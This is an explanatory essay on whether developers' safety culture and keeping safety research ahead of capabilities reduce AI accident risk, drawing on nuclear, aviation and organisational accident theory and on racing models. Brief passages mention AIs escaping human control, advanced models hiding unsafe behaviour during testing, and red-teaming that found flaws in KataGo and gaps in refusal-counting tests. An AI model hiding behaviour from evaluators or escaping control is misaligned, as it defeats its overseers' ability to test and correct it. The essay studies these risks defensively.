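# Safety culture and the pace of AI: can developers lower accident risk by how they work and by keeping safety research ahead of capabilities?

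## What the two claims say

An accident in artificial intelligence (AI) is harm that an AI system causes although nobody intended it. In misuse, by contrast, a person sets out to do damage, and the system may work exactly as designed. People who worry about accidents at AI developers, the companies that train and release large AI models, often make two claims about how to reduce them. The first is that developers with a strong safety culture have fewer accidents. Safety culture here means the shared values, habits and practices that determine how an organisation treats safety when it conflicts with other goals. The second is that accidents become less likely when safety research stays ahead of general capabilities, meaning a model's broad competence at ordinary tasks such as reasoning, coding and planning.

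*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), by Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside of the Center for AI Safety, makes both claims in a single chapter. The researchers sort the possible sources of catastrophe into malicious use, racing between companies or states, failures inside organisations, and "rogue" AIs that escape human control. They discuss accidents under organisational failures, and they include the balance between safety and capabilities research there because they think most developers do not know how to improve safety faster than capabilities. They follow the sociologist Charles Perrow, who called accidents "normal" in sufficiently complex systems, and they want organisations to keep small failures from growing into large ones. Both claims are therefore about probabilities, so one accident at a careful developer would not refute them.

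The paper's example of an AI accident comes from OpenAI. Researchers training a model to write helpful, uplifting text flipped the sign of the reward, the number that training pushes a model to maximise, during a code clean-up. Overnight the model began to produce hate-filled and sexually explicit text, and nobody stopped it. The paper describes no harm to anyone outside the company, so this is probably better called a "near miss", an event that could have caused an accident but did not.

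The hazard in that case was code in which one wrong sign could reverse the aim of training while nobody was watching. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, the forerunner of the 2023 chapter, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) define a hazard as a source of danger with the potential to harm. They also recognise "systemic" hazards, which arise from social factors such as management and safety culture. They write risk as hazard × exposure × vulnerability, where the multiplication sign loosely represents interaction. A chemical plant can reduce hazard by switching to milder chemicals, exposure by moving away from towns, and vulnerability by giving its workers protective clothing. An AI developer that delays a release reduces exposure but not the hazard, and the delay is useful only if somebody uses the time to remove the hazard.

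### Safety culture, from Chernobyl to AI

The term "safety culture" comes from nuclear power. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, an expert group that advises the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) introduced the term in its report on the accident that year. The group first put the main blame on the operators. It later shifted much of the blame to the reactor's design, although in the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1993) it stood by its general conclusions about the causes.

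The standard definition of safety culture comes from the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), which describes it as the set of characteristics and attitudes, in organisations and individuals, that ensures safety issues at nuclear plants "receive the attention warranted by their significance". Other industries use looser wording. In *What is safety culture?*, Britain's rail safety body, RSSB, lists several competing definitions, including "the way we do things around here", and acknowledges that none is universal.

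Under the nuclear definition, an organisation with a strong safety culture gives every hazard the attention it warrants, so it will have fewer accidents more or less by definition. The reasoning is also circular when people judge culture by results. The IAEA's advisers treat a plant's long-run safety performance as a reflection of its culture, and Hendrycks and colleagues would take a scarcity of small failures as a sign that a developer's culture is strong. If the accident record is the measure of culture, nobody can use it to show that culture prevents accidents. Researchers who want to test that claim need a separate measure. The usual one is safety climate, which is what employees say, mostly in surveys, about the priority their organisation gives to safety.

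With culture and accidents measured apart, the claim is a chain of three premises and a conclusion:

1. Leaders' priorities shape what staff report.
2. Staff reports reveal hazards that the organisation would otherwise miss.
3. The organisation fixes those hazards before they cause harm.

Conclusion: developers whose leaders put safety first have fewer accidents.

The IAEA's advisers hold that safety culture "flows down" from what senior management does. Their reasoning is mostly about incentives. If a plant pays its managers for output alone, they learn to keep quiet about anything that might stop production. If it punishes honest mistakes, staff hide them. The advisers still want discipline for gross negligence and repeated deficiency, but they admit that the balance is delicate.

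Fear of punishment is only one reason people stay silent. Lee (2021), in *Understanding nurses’ experiences with near‐miss error reporting omissions in large hospitals*, interviewed nine nurses and found that some near misses went unreported because nurses did not recognise them as near misses or found the reporting system confusing. Nine interviews cannot show how common this is, but they suggest that a company's staff could report very little even if its chief executive is sincere about safety.

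The usual explanation for why reports reveal hazards is the psychologist James Reason's "Swiss cheese" model, which *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* describes. A series of barriers stands between a hazard and the people it could hurt. Each barrier has holes that open and close at random, and harm follows when holes in all the barriers line up. In a near miss, the hazard gets through several barriers before something stops it, so a report of the event shows the organisation where the holes are without anyone being hurt. High-reliability organisations, which run hazardous operations for long periods with very few serious accidents, study near misses for this reason.

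This premise holds less well for AI than for nuclear power. Engineers understand the physics of a reactor, but nobody fully understands why a large neural network behaves as it does, and staff cannot report problems they have no means of noticing. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go better than any human. Researchers who deliberately attacked it found a flaw that let amateurs beat it consistently. Openness among its developers would not have revealed the flaw if nobody had looked for it. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore include active searching in their account of safety culture: a questioning attitude among staff, a habit of imagining the worst case, and outside "red teams" whom the developer invites to break its systems.

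Developers can also know about a risk and fail to fix it, as a fictional story in the chapter illustrates. A company's chief risk officer warns that the next model could help hackers. The other executives answer that competitors do less and that the last release turned out fine. The officer gives way and later resigns, and the company releases a model that terrorists use to steal nuclear and biological secrets. Reporting worked in this story, but the executives did not act on the warning. Strictly, the story is about misuse rather than an accident. The developer's negligence looks the same in both cases, but evidence about accidents does not automatically apply to harms caused by an intelligent adversary who is looking for weaknesses.

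### Why the order of arrival might matter

The sequencing claim has a different shape:

1. New general capabilities bring new hazards.
2. Safeguards against those hazards take time to develop and test.

The conclusion is that using a capability before its safeguards are in place creates a period of exposure, which makes accidents more likely than if the safeguards had come first.

Hendrycks and colleagues support the link between capabilities and hazards by pointing to abilities that surprised the models' developers. A developer can hardly prepare for behaviour it did not know was possible. They do not claim that greater capability only adds hazards. A more capable model may also be more reliable and avoid mistakes that a weaker one would make, so the premise holds only if the new hazards outweigh those that disappear, which could be true of only some capabilities.

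The premise about time rests largely on history. Asbestos and leaded petrol were in wide use long before their dangers became clear, and Heartbleed, a serious flaw in software that secures internet traffic, went unnoticed for years. The paper concludes that developers should release new systems slowly, so that flaws surface while few people are exposed to them. Hendrycks and Mazeika add an argument for starting safety work early. They cite a 1984 report for the US Department of Defense, which estimated that about 75% of safety-critical decisions come early in a system's development, and they note that safety features cost more to add near the end. They also give the early internet as a warning, because its designers left security out of many protocols and users have suffered the consequences since. It is unclear how far the 75% figure applies to AI, since the report was about aircraft, and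 developers can retrain or patch a model after release but can't rebuild an airframe that way.

Keeping safety research "ahead" of capabilities can mean two things, and each calls for different evidence. It can mean that a particular safeguard is ready before the capability it guards against, or that safety improves relative to general capabilities. The 2022 and 2023 texts mostly use the second meaning, which Hendrycks and Mazeika call the safety-capabilities balance. A developer could improve faster on safety than on capabilities all year and still release a model whose worst hazard has no safeguard. The second meaning is still useful for checking what counts as safety work. For example, tuning a model to users' preferences makes it produce less toxic language, but it also makes the model better at planning and writing code, because users prefer clever assistants. The overall risk may therefore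 not fall, even though the model scores better on safety.

Hendrycks and colleagues build on the relative version to propose that at least 30% of a developer's research scientists work on safety. Differential technological development would apply the same logic across a whole field, speeding up protective technologies and holding back dangerous ones. Ideally, Hendrycks and colleagues say, developers would spend years testing each generation of systems before starting work on the next.

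Some people inside the companies now seem to want something like that. In November 2026 Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules* relayed an Axios report that employees at Anthropic and OpenAI feared their most advanced internal models might become too capable to release safely. Some questioned whether to keep training more capable models before better safety methods exist. This account is second-hand and relies on unnamed sources, so it shows that people close to the work dispute the claim but offers little evidence about who is right.

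A company can change its own culture, but sequencing, the order in which capabilities and safeguards arrive, also depends on its rivals. Culture and sequencing depend on each other to some degree, because a developer with a poor culture may skip an existing safeguard to meet a launch date, and even the most conscientious staff cannot install one that nobody has invented.

### Two pacing problems

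Writers on AI use "pacing problem" for two different gaps. The older use concerns law. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, describes it in the Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021) as a technology affecting society too quickly for governments to protect people through laws and regulations. The phrase was already the subtitle of *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011), by Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, which covered nanotechnology, biotechnology and robotics as well as computing. Verfassungsblog (2023) gives an example from AI. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in 2021 without defining general-purpose AI, because the draft covered systems built for specific purposes, and ChatGPT was released while legislators were still working on the Act.

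Marchant's answer is "soft law", meaning guidelines, private standards and codes of conduct that courts don't enforce directly. He and a colleague collected 634 such programmes for AI and found that about two-thirds had no public mechanism for ensuring they delivered what they promised. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a law review article, disputes the premise that fast technological change calls for equally fast lawmaking, a view it calls intuitive, widely held and often wrong.

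The newer use concerns safety methods that fall behind capabilities, which is the gap the sequencing claim is about. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, from November 2026, reports on a paper in which Anthropic argued that common tests may miss how a model behaves in practice. Many of these tests send a single prompt and count refusals. A model could pass and still give harmful information in a long conversation after the user has gradually shifted the context.

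The two claims call for different remedies. Passing a law quickly does not produce a test that works, and a good test changes little if no law or company rule requires anyone to act on the result. Scepticism about hurried lawmaking is also not evidence about whether safety research is keeping up.

### What a lower accident probability means

Suppose each release of a new model carries a probability *p* of a serious accident, and the releases are independent of one another. The chance of at least one accident in *n* releases is then 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Over 20 releases, that chance is 18.2% if *p* is 1% and 2.0% if *p* is 0.1%. It passes one half at the 69th release if *p* is 1%, and at the 693rd if *p* is 0.1%.

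Hendrycks and Mazeika express such gains in "nines of reliability". If *s* is the chance that nothing goes wrong, the number of nines is −log₁₀(1 − *s*), so 99% is two nines and 99.9% is three. Each extra nine cuts the probability of failure tenfold and, if failures occur at a constant average rate, makes the expected time until a failure ten times longer. They think these gains matter most for existential risks, which would permanently curtail humanity's potential and leave nobody able to learn from the failure.

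Real releases are not independent, because successive models share code, training methods and staff, so several of them may have the same undiscovered flaw. The risk per release may also change, and according to the sequencing claim it will rise if safeguards lag. If the risk starts at 0.1% and doubles after every five releases, the chance of at least one accident in twenty releases is 7.2%, more than three times what it would be if the risk stayed at 0.1%.

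By the same arithmetic, a clean record is weak evidence of safety. A developer with a 1% risk of a serious accident per release has an 81.8% chance of getting through 20 releases without one, and a developer with a 0.1% risk has a 98.0% chance, so both will probably look safe. It would take about 299 clean releases in a row to make a risk as high as 1% implausible by the usual 5% statistical standard.

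### What evidence could bear on the claims

Because serious accidents are rare, most of the evidence on culture has to come from outside AI. Case studies of disasters can trace a warning through an organisation and show where people stopped acting on it, which bears directly on the premises about reporting and fixing. But investigators choose these cases because they ended in disaster, and they know the outcome when they start looking for causes. Surveys that compare safety climate with accident rates cover many workplaces at once, but they don't establish which affects the other, since a bad accident can make employees rate their managers lower. A trial that changes the culture in some workplaces and not in others addresses that problem, but it will seldom run long enough to observe a catastrophe, and a result from hospitals may not hold at a software company.

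On sequencing safety research ahead of capabilities, mathematical models can show under what assumptions a delay lowers the total risk, but their results are only as reliable as those assumptions. Benchmark experiments can test whether a method improves safety scores without also raising capabilities, though these scores don't measure how often accidents happen. Counts of safety papers and staff measure effort. Actual pauses show whether developers are able to slow down, but nobody can observe what would have happened if they had carried on.

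Hendrycks and Mazeika warn against expecting any one study to show a direct link from cause to accident. They argue that many factors contribute to accidents in complex systems and feed back on each other, so demanding a single root cause would wrongly dismiss diffuse influences such as culture. That is a fair point about accidents, but it also makes the culture claim harder to refute, because supporters can always say the influence was indirect. The reasonable response is to look for agreement between kinds of evidence with different weaknesses.

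AI developers' own record is the most relevant evidence and the hardest to interpret. Wray (2026), in *AI companies shouldn't wait for failure to build safeguards*, cites Stanford University's AI Index, which shows documented AI incidents rising 55%, from 233 in 2024 to 362 in 2025. Those totals do not separate accidents from misuse or adjust for the growth in AI use. Incident counts also depend on reporting habits, because a developer that encourages staff to report every anomaly will record more incidents than one where staff have learned to keep quiet.

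## Theories of why organisations have accidents

The claim that a better safety culture lowers accident risk assumes that an organisation can find and fix its hazards in time if it tries hard enough. Sociologists have debated that assumption since the 1980s. Charles Perrow argued that some systems will have serious accidents however carefully people run them. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, responded by studying organisations that run dangerous systems and very rarely have serious accidents. If Perrow is right, and if AI development is the kind of system he had in mind, a better culture would prevent only some accidents. Preventing the rest would require designing the system differently or not building it.

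### Perrow's two dimensions

Perrow started from the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a small fault became a crisis partly because the operators misunderstood the state of the reactor. His book *Normal Accidents* (1984) sorts systems by two properties. Interactive complexity means that parts can affect one another in unplanned sequences that operators cannot see or quickly understand. Tight coupling means there is no slack between the parts, so trouble in one reaches the next before anyone can step in. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a muddle in one department can last for weeks without harming another. A simple production line may be tightly coupled, but when it stops everyone can see why. In a system with both properties, operators don't have the time they need to work out what is happening.

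Psych Safety's *Normal Accidents* explains that Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they follow inevitably from the system's own characteristics. They need not be frequent. An accident that is bound to happen eventually may still be far less likely in any given year at one plant than at another, so the claim that safety culture lowers accident risk can be true even if accidents are inevitable. That claim is harder to defend if a stronger version of the theory is right. PSNet's *Normal Accidents* (2019), a summary on a US government patient-safety site, states that in some settings a major accident becomes more probable over time, whatever steps people take to increase safety.

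Perrow doubted safeguards because each one adds a part that can fail in its own ways and interact with everything else. In 1966, a piece of zirconium broke off inside the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan, where engineers had added it as a safety feature. It blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. A backup can also share a weakness with the thing it backs up, and people who trust a backup may take more risks. More slack would help, but Psych Safety points out that complex, tightly coupled systems are also more efficient, so their owners would have to give up some of that efficiency.

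The theory fits the accident record badly. In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) point out that Perrow classed nuclear weapons and aircraft as complex, tightly coupled systems, although no nuclear weapon had ever detonated by accident and airliners rarely crash. He put manufacturing in the category where he expected the fewest accidents, but many oil refineries and chemical plants have high accident rates. Perrow admitted that he might have judged how tightly coupled some systems were from a rough idea of how often they had accidents, which would make his argument circular.

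Leveson and colleagues accept that complexity and coupling raise risk, but they think Perrow was wrong to treat both as fixed features of an industry, because engineers largely choose them. For example, the designers of air traffic control divided the sky into sectors that barely interact, and they keep aircraft far enough apart for a controller to correct a mistake. Engineers can also make a system safer without adding parts. Replacing a dangerous material with a harmless one, for instance, may leave the system simpler.

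### The high-reliability reply

According to Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind*, in 1984 the political scientist Todd La Porte, the psychologist Karlene Roberts and the physicist Gene Rochlin began to study organisations that did hazardous work every day but had few accidents. These included nuclear power stations, electricity networks and air traffic control. La Porte also arranged for the team to do fieldwork on two US Navy aircraft carriers.

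The carriers were the most surprising case. In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) judged flight operations at sea to be the most extreme and least stable of the activities they studied. Utilities and air traffic control rely on long training and steady teams, whereas a carrier has a young, largely inexperienced crew, loses half its officers each year and must rebuild its working environment from scratch about every eighteen months. They found that carriers performed very well despite this. They also found that the steep formal hierarchy left room for considerable flexibility in daily work, although they had expected a ship run strictly by the rules.

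Karl Weick, Kathleen Sutcliffe and a colleague later condensed this research into five principles:

- Preoccupation with failure. Staff treat a near miss or a small irregularity as information about the state of the system, and they investigate it even though nobody came to harm.
- Reluctance to simplify. Staff distrust labels that make a problem sound familiar. Before the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, NASA managers regarded foam breaking off the fuel tank as a maintenance matter, which is just the sort of label the principle warns against.
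- Sensitivity to operations. Managers keep track of what people on the front line are doing now, as opposed to what the plan had them doing. Maintenance crews are a good source, because, as Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, observe, their work often turns up weak signs that risk is building.
- Commitment to resilience. The organisation assumes that something will get past its defences, and it practises recovering. Some software firms deliberately inject faults into their live systems for this purpose.
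- Deference to expertise. In a crisis the decision passes to whoever knows most about the problem, whatever that person's rank. On a carrier even the lowest-ranking sailor can abort a landing.

The Navy's aircraft losses fell from 776 in 1954 to seven in 2015, according to Navy figures cited by Flight Safety Australia. These totals aren't adjusted for how much the Navy flew, and it also introduced better equipment over the decades, including angled flight decks and mirror landing systems. It is impossible to tell from the two totals how much of the fall came from the way crews worked.

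A deeper weakness of the research is that the Berkeley team picked organisations with good records and described what they did. Leveson and colleagues object that this cannot show that the practices caused the records, since accident-prone organisations might have the same practices. They add that safety conflicted little with the other goals of the organisations in the sample. A peacetime carrier can cancel flying in bad weather with little loss, and air traffic control exists to prevent collisions. A company that has to ship a product faces a conflict between shipping and safety that these organisations do not. *High reliability organizations* (2019) still treats as an open question whether any set of practices consistently and significantly reduces accidents in high-risk work, or whether the high-reliability organisation is an illusion.

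The two camps disagree most sharply about redundancy. On an aircraft carrier, at least three people control the setting of the arresting gear, which stops landing aircraft. The Berkeley researchers saw this duplication as a strength, whereas Perrow would see it as added complexity. Leveson and colleagues think the two sides generalise from different kinds of failure. Three people can catch one person's slip but will not catch an error in the design they all work from.

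### Sagan's test on nuclear weapons

The political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two theories against each other in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using formerly classified archives on US nuclear weapons. This was a hard test for Perrow's theory, because high-reliability practices should work in the military if they work anywhere. The military had overwhelming reasons to avoid an accident, could afford backups, and could train and discipline its staff to a degree that few companies can. Sagan still found a history of close calls, some previously unknown.

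Sagan's conference abstract, *Limits of safety*, gives three reasons why safety has severe limits in such organisations. They are so complex that extra safety devices often produce hidden common-mode failures, in which a single cause defeats several devices. They are also so tightly coupled that one failure quickly causes others. The third reason is political. People in the organisation have their own interests to protect, which limits what it learns from accidents and near-accidents. Sagan expected countries with new nuclear forces to run even greater risks.

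No weapon detonated, however, and Leveson and colleagues note that a reader could take the same events as proof of luck or of a robust system. The close calls alone can't show which reading is right. Sagan's finding about learning is a stronger challenge to the high-reliability account, which depends on people studying near misses honestly. He found that they had motives not to, even when they were handling nuclear weapons. This matters for AI developers that rely on staff reports to reveal hazards, because a team that reports a fault in its own model may be delaying its own launch.

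### When the layers fail together

Sagan's hidden common-mode failures are easiest to understand with a numerical example. In James Reason's Swiss cheese model, harm follows when holes in successive barriers line up. If a developer has four independent layers of checks, and each misses 10% of the failures that reach it, then 0.01% of failures get through all four (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1).

Now suppose that schedule pressure disables all four layers in 1% of cases. Staff skip the tests, the reviewer signs without reading and nobody watches the monitoring. In the other 99% of cases the layers work as before. The share that gets through is then 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0001, which is 1.01%, about a hundred times higher. The arithmetic looks like this for a million failures:

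| | Caught only by the last layer | Through all four layers |
|---|---|---|
| Layers independent | 900 | 100 |
| Pressure disables all four in 1% of cases | 891 | 10,099 |

The number of near misses at the last layer hardly changes, while accidents rise a hundredfold. A developer that judged its safety by counting these near misses would not notice the increase, because schedule pressure lets failures straight through without leaving a near miss to report. Real pressure would probably weaken some checks more than others, so this is an extreme case, but it shows a limit of near-miss reporting.

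In the same calculation, adding a fifth layer that also fails under schedule pressure reduces accidents by less than 1%. Halving the share of cases in which pressure disables the checks roughly halves accidents. Adding a fifth layer that still catches 90% of failures under that pressure, perhaps because its staff work for another organisation, cuts accidents by 90%. On these assumptions, a developer reduces accidents far more by making one check independent of its launch schedule than by adding another check that depends on the schedule.

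Independent checks seem to be rare in AI safety research. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) coded ten papers on alignment (making capable AI systems act acceptably by human standards). None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external red-team study of its central claim. With only ten papers and one coder, the true share of papers citing such a check could be as high as about 28%.

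### How a departure becomes normal

Under schedule pressure, people can disable a check in an afternoon. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described a slower process, the normalisation of deviance, in her 1996 study of the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger.

The process begins with a result that the design did not allow for, such as wear on a part that should show none. Engineers investigate, conclude that there is still some margin and approve another use, and nothing goes wrong. The next time they see that much wear, they regard it as expected and no longer have to justify it. When slightly worse wear appears, they compare it with the level they last accepted instead of with the original design. Meanwhile, successful uses accumulate, and anyone who objects must now prove that the part is unsafe this time, whereas at first those who wanted to use it had to prove that it was safe.

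This sequence can happen even when everyone is careful and honest, because people infer too much from success. Each use without a disaster adds to the team's confidence, but a run of them is only weak evidence that the part is safe. A run of clean releases is similarly weak evidence of safety for an AI developer.

The process can also occur where staff report problems freely. According to Kroll and colleagues, a few engineers repeatedly warned about launching Challenger in the cold, but the launch went ahead because of pressures at NASA and its contractor. The last premise of the safety culture argument, that the organisation fixes the hazards it hears about, therefore failed.

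This finding is awkward for high-reliability research. Its supporters admire front-line workers who get round foolish rules to keep a system safe, but a harmful departure from the rules may also look like sensible flexibility to the people involved. Leveson and colleagues cite cases where operators prevented accidents by ignoring procedures and many others where doing so caused accidents. They say the information needed to tell these cases apart is usually available only in hindsight. A developer could require staff to compare every exception with the original standard, regardless of what it accepted last time. That would slow the drift, but staff would lose some of the flexibility that impressed the Berkeley team.

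### Safety as a property of the whole system

Every account so far, apart from some of Perrow's examples, attributes accidents to something that failed. The spacecraft Mars Polar Lander crashed even though all its parts worked as designed. Leveson and colleagues explain that its landing legs produced a spurious signal as they unfolded during the descent, which engineers knew was normal. The software was specified to treat that signal as a sign that the craft had landed, so it shut down the engines. The designers had not thought through how the legs and the software would interact.

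Leveson takes this to show that reliability and safety are different properties. A part is reliable if it meets its specification, and a system is safe if it causes no unacceptable losses. A chemical plant may turn out its product reliably for years while poisoning its neighbours. A single valve can't be called safe or unsafe on its own, because that depends on what it connects to. The Swiss cheese model doesn't account for the lander, since no layer had a hole. Kroll and colleagues make a related criticism, that the model treats failures as random when they depend on how the system is built.

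Leveson's alternative, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Modeling and Processes), treats safety as a problem of control. Analysts first write down the constraints the system must never violate, for example that the power must be off whenever the door to a high-voltage source is open. They then map who enforces each constraint, from the regulator through company managers to the operator or the software, and what feedback shows whether it holds. Finally, they look for places where someone's picture of the system could become wrong. A health minister who hears nothing about contaminated water will believe that the supply is clean, much as the lander's software registered a landing that had not happened. STAMP counts shared values and habits among the controls, so analysts examine culture as part of the system.

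When the method was used to simulate NASA's programme to return people to the Moon, trying to speed up development seriously damaged the safety of the design and shortened the schedule by less than 2%, mainly because haste led to rework. Emphasising safety early improved both schedule and budget. If AI development behaved in the same way, rushing would save developers very little time. But this is a model of one space programme, built by the people who promote the method. Unlike a space programme, a software company can release an unfinished product and repair it later.

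Kroll and colleagues want developers to use STAMP, although they are unsure how well it will work for AI. Engineers specify an aircraft's controls in rules, whereas a neural network learns its behaviour from examples, so it's harder to write down what it should do. They also worry that the more detailed an analysis is, the more readily people will take passing it as proof of safety. Their main point about AI, which follows from Leveson's, is that a good score on a safety benchmark describes one component, and the model could still cause harm once someone connects it to other software and to people who rely on it.

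### Do the theories carry over to AI developers?

Perrow gives research and development firms as an example of complex systems that need not be dangerous. An AI developer is partly a research firm, but its products can be tightly coupled to everyone else. Kroll and colleagues recall that one badly formatted update to a widely used security program crashed computers around the world and disrupted transport and finance. A developer can loosen this coupling by releasing a model to a few users first, or by making a person approve a model's actions before it takes them. Both measures sacrifice speed, as one would expect from Perrow's theory.

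High-reliability practices face bigger obstacles. La Porte and a colleague wrote that people in the organisations they studied "know almost everything technical about what they are doing", which nobody who trains a large neural network could claim. Navaie contrasts alignment with commercial aviation, where designers aim for a probability of catastrophic failure below one in a billion per flight hour. He thinks a similar numerical target would be meaningless for alignment at present, because researchers have no data on base rates and no well-defined list of ways to fail, and the subject keeps changing. He adds that an advanced model may hide unsafe behaviour during testing, a problem that other high-reliability fields largely do not have.

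The pace of change is another difficulty. Leveson and colleagues report only a few major changes in nearly 75 years of carrier aviation, and say air traffic control had stayed essentially the same for 30 years. AI developers replace their main product every few months. Turnover on carriers suggests that an organisation can stay safe while its people change, but those crews were learning a job that stayed much the same. At an AI developer, the people and the technology change at the same time, and lessons from one model's near misses may not apply to the next.

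AI developers also do research, which the organisations the Berkeley team studied mostly did not. A carrier crew repeats the same task thousands of times and knows within seconds whether a landing has gone wrong, whereas a researcher tries new things and may not know whether a strange result is a fault or a discovery. The normalisation of deviance is also hard to spot without a standard to deviate from, and a developer may have to write the standard for a new capability after seeing the results it will be used to judge.

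Some safety practices from aircraft carriers should transfer fairly easily to AI developers. Leveson and colleagues argue that a sailor can safely abort a landing without knowing what is happening elsewhere, because the carrier usually has little traffic around it and aborting is almost always the safe choice. Stopping a training run is similar because it wastes money but is unlikely to hurt anyone, so a developer could let even its most junior engineer do it. Withdrawing a model that hospitals already depend on could create new dangers, as aborting a landing can at a busy airport, where the pilot may fly towards an aircraft taking off from another runway.

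Kroll and colleagues, one of whom works at Google Research, reject the idea that AI is too new for older safety science to apply. They say that conventional software and hardware have always surprised their makers, and that conditions that preceded past disasters, such as constant time pressure and a dislike of bad news, are widespread in the technology industry. They are probably right about the organisational failings, since a manager can ignore a warning about a model as easily as one about a reactor. But their argument is a weaker answer to Navaie's concern about models that behave differently under test, because managers may never receive a warning about those models.

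### Why nobody can install a culture

Kroll and colleagues also do not think that adopting the right culture is enough to make a developer safe. They cite the sociologist Susan Silbey's warning that engineers often treat culture as something to install, like an operating system. In their view, culture affects which actions people regard as legitimate, but does not by itself make those actions happen. For example, a junior pilot may feel entitled to overrule a captain, but this only has an effect if the organisation has already decided to accept a short-term loss to avoid a catastrophe.

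Experiments on team decisions have found that an official critic, or devil's advocate, has limited effect when the dissent is insincere or colleagues see it as a formality. A company could appoint a head of safety, hold the meetings and file the documents without changing its launch plans. Kroll and colleagues conclude that critics need independence, access to information, protection from retaliation and real influence over decisions.

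Their counterexample to the claim that software is different comes from the large technology companies, which keep enormous, constantly changing services running through site reliability engineering. This discipline combines technical tools with rules about who may take which risks. Its central tool is the error budget, which is the amount of downtime a service is allowed. For example, a company that promises 99.9% availability can tolerate about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. If outages use up that allowance, engineers can delay new features, on grounds agreed in advance, until the service is stable again. Senior managers can usually overrule them, but the rules are designed to make this difficult and require a written review afterwards.

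The error budget addresses the weakness Vaughan identified. Managers commit to a reliability threshold before they know which product it will delay, so nobody has to win the same argument before each launch. Some founders of site reliability engineering claim this removes politics from the negotiation. Kroll and colleagues think it only moves the politics to an earlier stage, when managers agree to value a reputation for reliability above the next release.

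The example is encouraging, but preventing outages is easier than preventing catastrophes. Kroll and colleagues do not compare companies that use the method with companies that don't, and they acknowledge that it aims for "the right amount" of failure. That is reasonable for outages, which are common, easy to measure and usually minor enough to learn from, but no company can set a monthly budget for catastrophes. An AI developer would have to budget for earlier events, such as failed safety tests or unexplained behaviour, and would need to know that these predict serious accidents. Uptime also serves a company's long-term interests, because customers leave when a service keeps failing. Where a safety measure serves neither the short-term nor the long-term interests of the company, Kroll and colleagues think the commitment has to come from outside, for instance through regulation.

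## Arguments and models about pace

Developers in a hurry have less time to investigate near misses and test safeguards. Laws and safety methods can both lag behind a technology. Competition adds a third pacing problem by forcing everyone to move faster than they would like.

### Laws, safety methods and rivals

Marchant describes the legal version of the pacing problem as one of speed. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, had already described a harder problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can easily change a technology while it is new, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, businesses and habits depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. A faster legislature would not escape this dilemma, because it would have to act before anyone knew what to prohibit. Slower adoption could help if people learn about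 the harms before they come to depend on the technology.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom was more concerned with the order in which technologies arrive. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, quotes the 2002 paper in which Bostrom named the idea. Bostrom thought that people probably could not prevent the development of a technology with large commercial potential, and that for some technologies a single breach of a ban could be fatal. But he thought they could influence how quickly each technology develops, and perhaps which comes first, for example by promoting vaccines and diagnostics while delaying biological weapons. Nielsen thinks Bostrom is too dismissive of bans, and compares them to the locks on his house, which are worth having even though they would not stop a determined burglar.

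Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, applies Bostrom's idea to individual AI abilities in *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*. It proposes that an international project have a monopoly only on very large training runs that aim to automate AI research or chip design, or to produce something as dangerous as an engineered pathogen. Governments would meanwhile use grants, prizes and advance purchase commitments to encourage AI that forecasts events, analyses policy or finds treaties that benefit both sides. The proposal's weak point, which Forethought acknowledges, is that a little extra training might turn a permitted model into a prohibited one.

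Competition can undermine both good laws and good priorities. A developer may know that a safeguard is missing and want to wait for it, but proceed anyway because waiting would let a rival win. Philosophers and economists have built mathematical models that show when this situation arises and what makes it worse.

### The race to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum *μ*, then chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions hold a team back. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise succeeds. The losers' precautions don't affect this probability, because only the first AI counts.

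A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The maximum skill level, *μ*, determines how much skill matters. Dropping every precaution adds only one point to a team's score, so when *μ* is large the more skilful team usually wins anyway.

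Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing its own choice alone. Suppose first that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. All teams then choose the same *s*, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth *s* × *e* to it, so the expected gain is *εse*/*μ*. The cost is the extra chance of disaster if it wins, which is *ε*/*n*. Gain and cost balance when

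*s* = *μ*/(*en*),

and teams choose total safety if the formula gives more than 1. More teams or more enmity therefore mean fewer precautions, while a greater role for skill means more.

Teams choose different levels of precaution when they know more. A team that knows only its own capability *x* chooses *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again up to a limit of 1, so weak teams take the fewest precautions. If every team knows every capability, only the leader's margin over the second team, *Δ*, matters, and the leader chooses *s* = *Δ*/*e*. If the leader took more precautions than that, the second team would gain by cutting its own precautions and winning.

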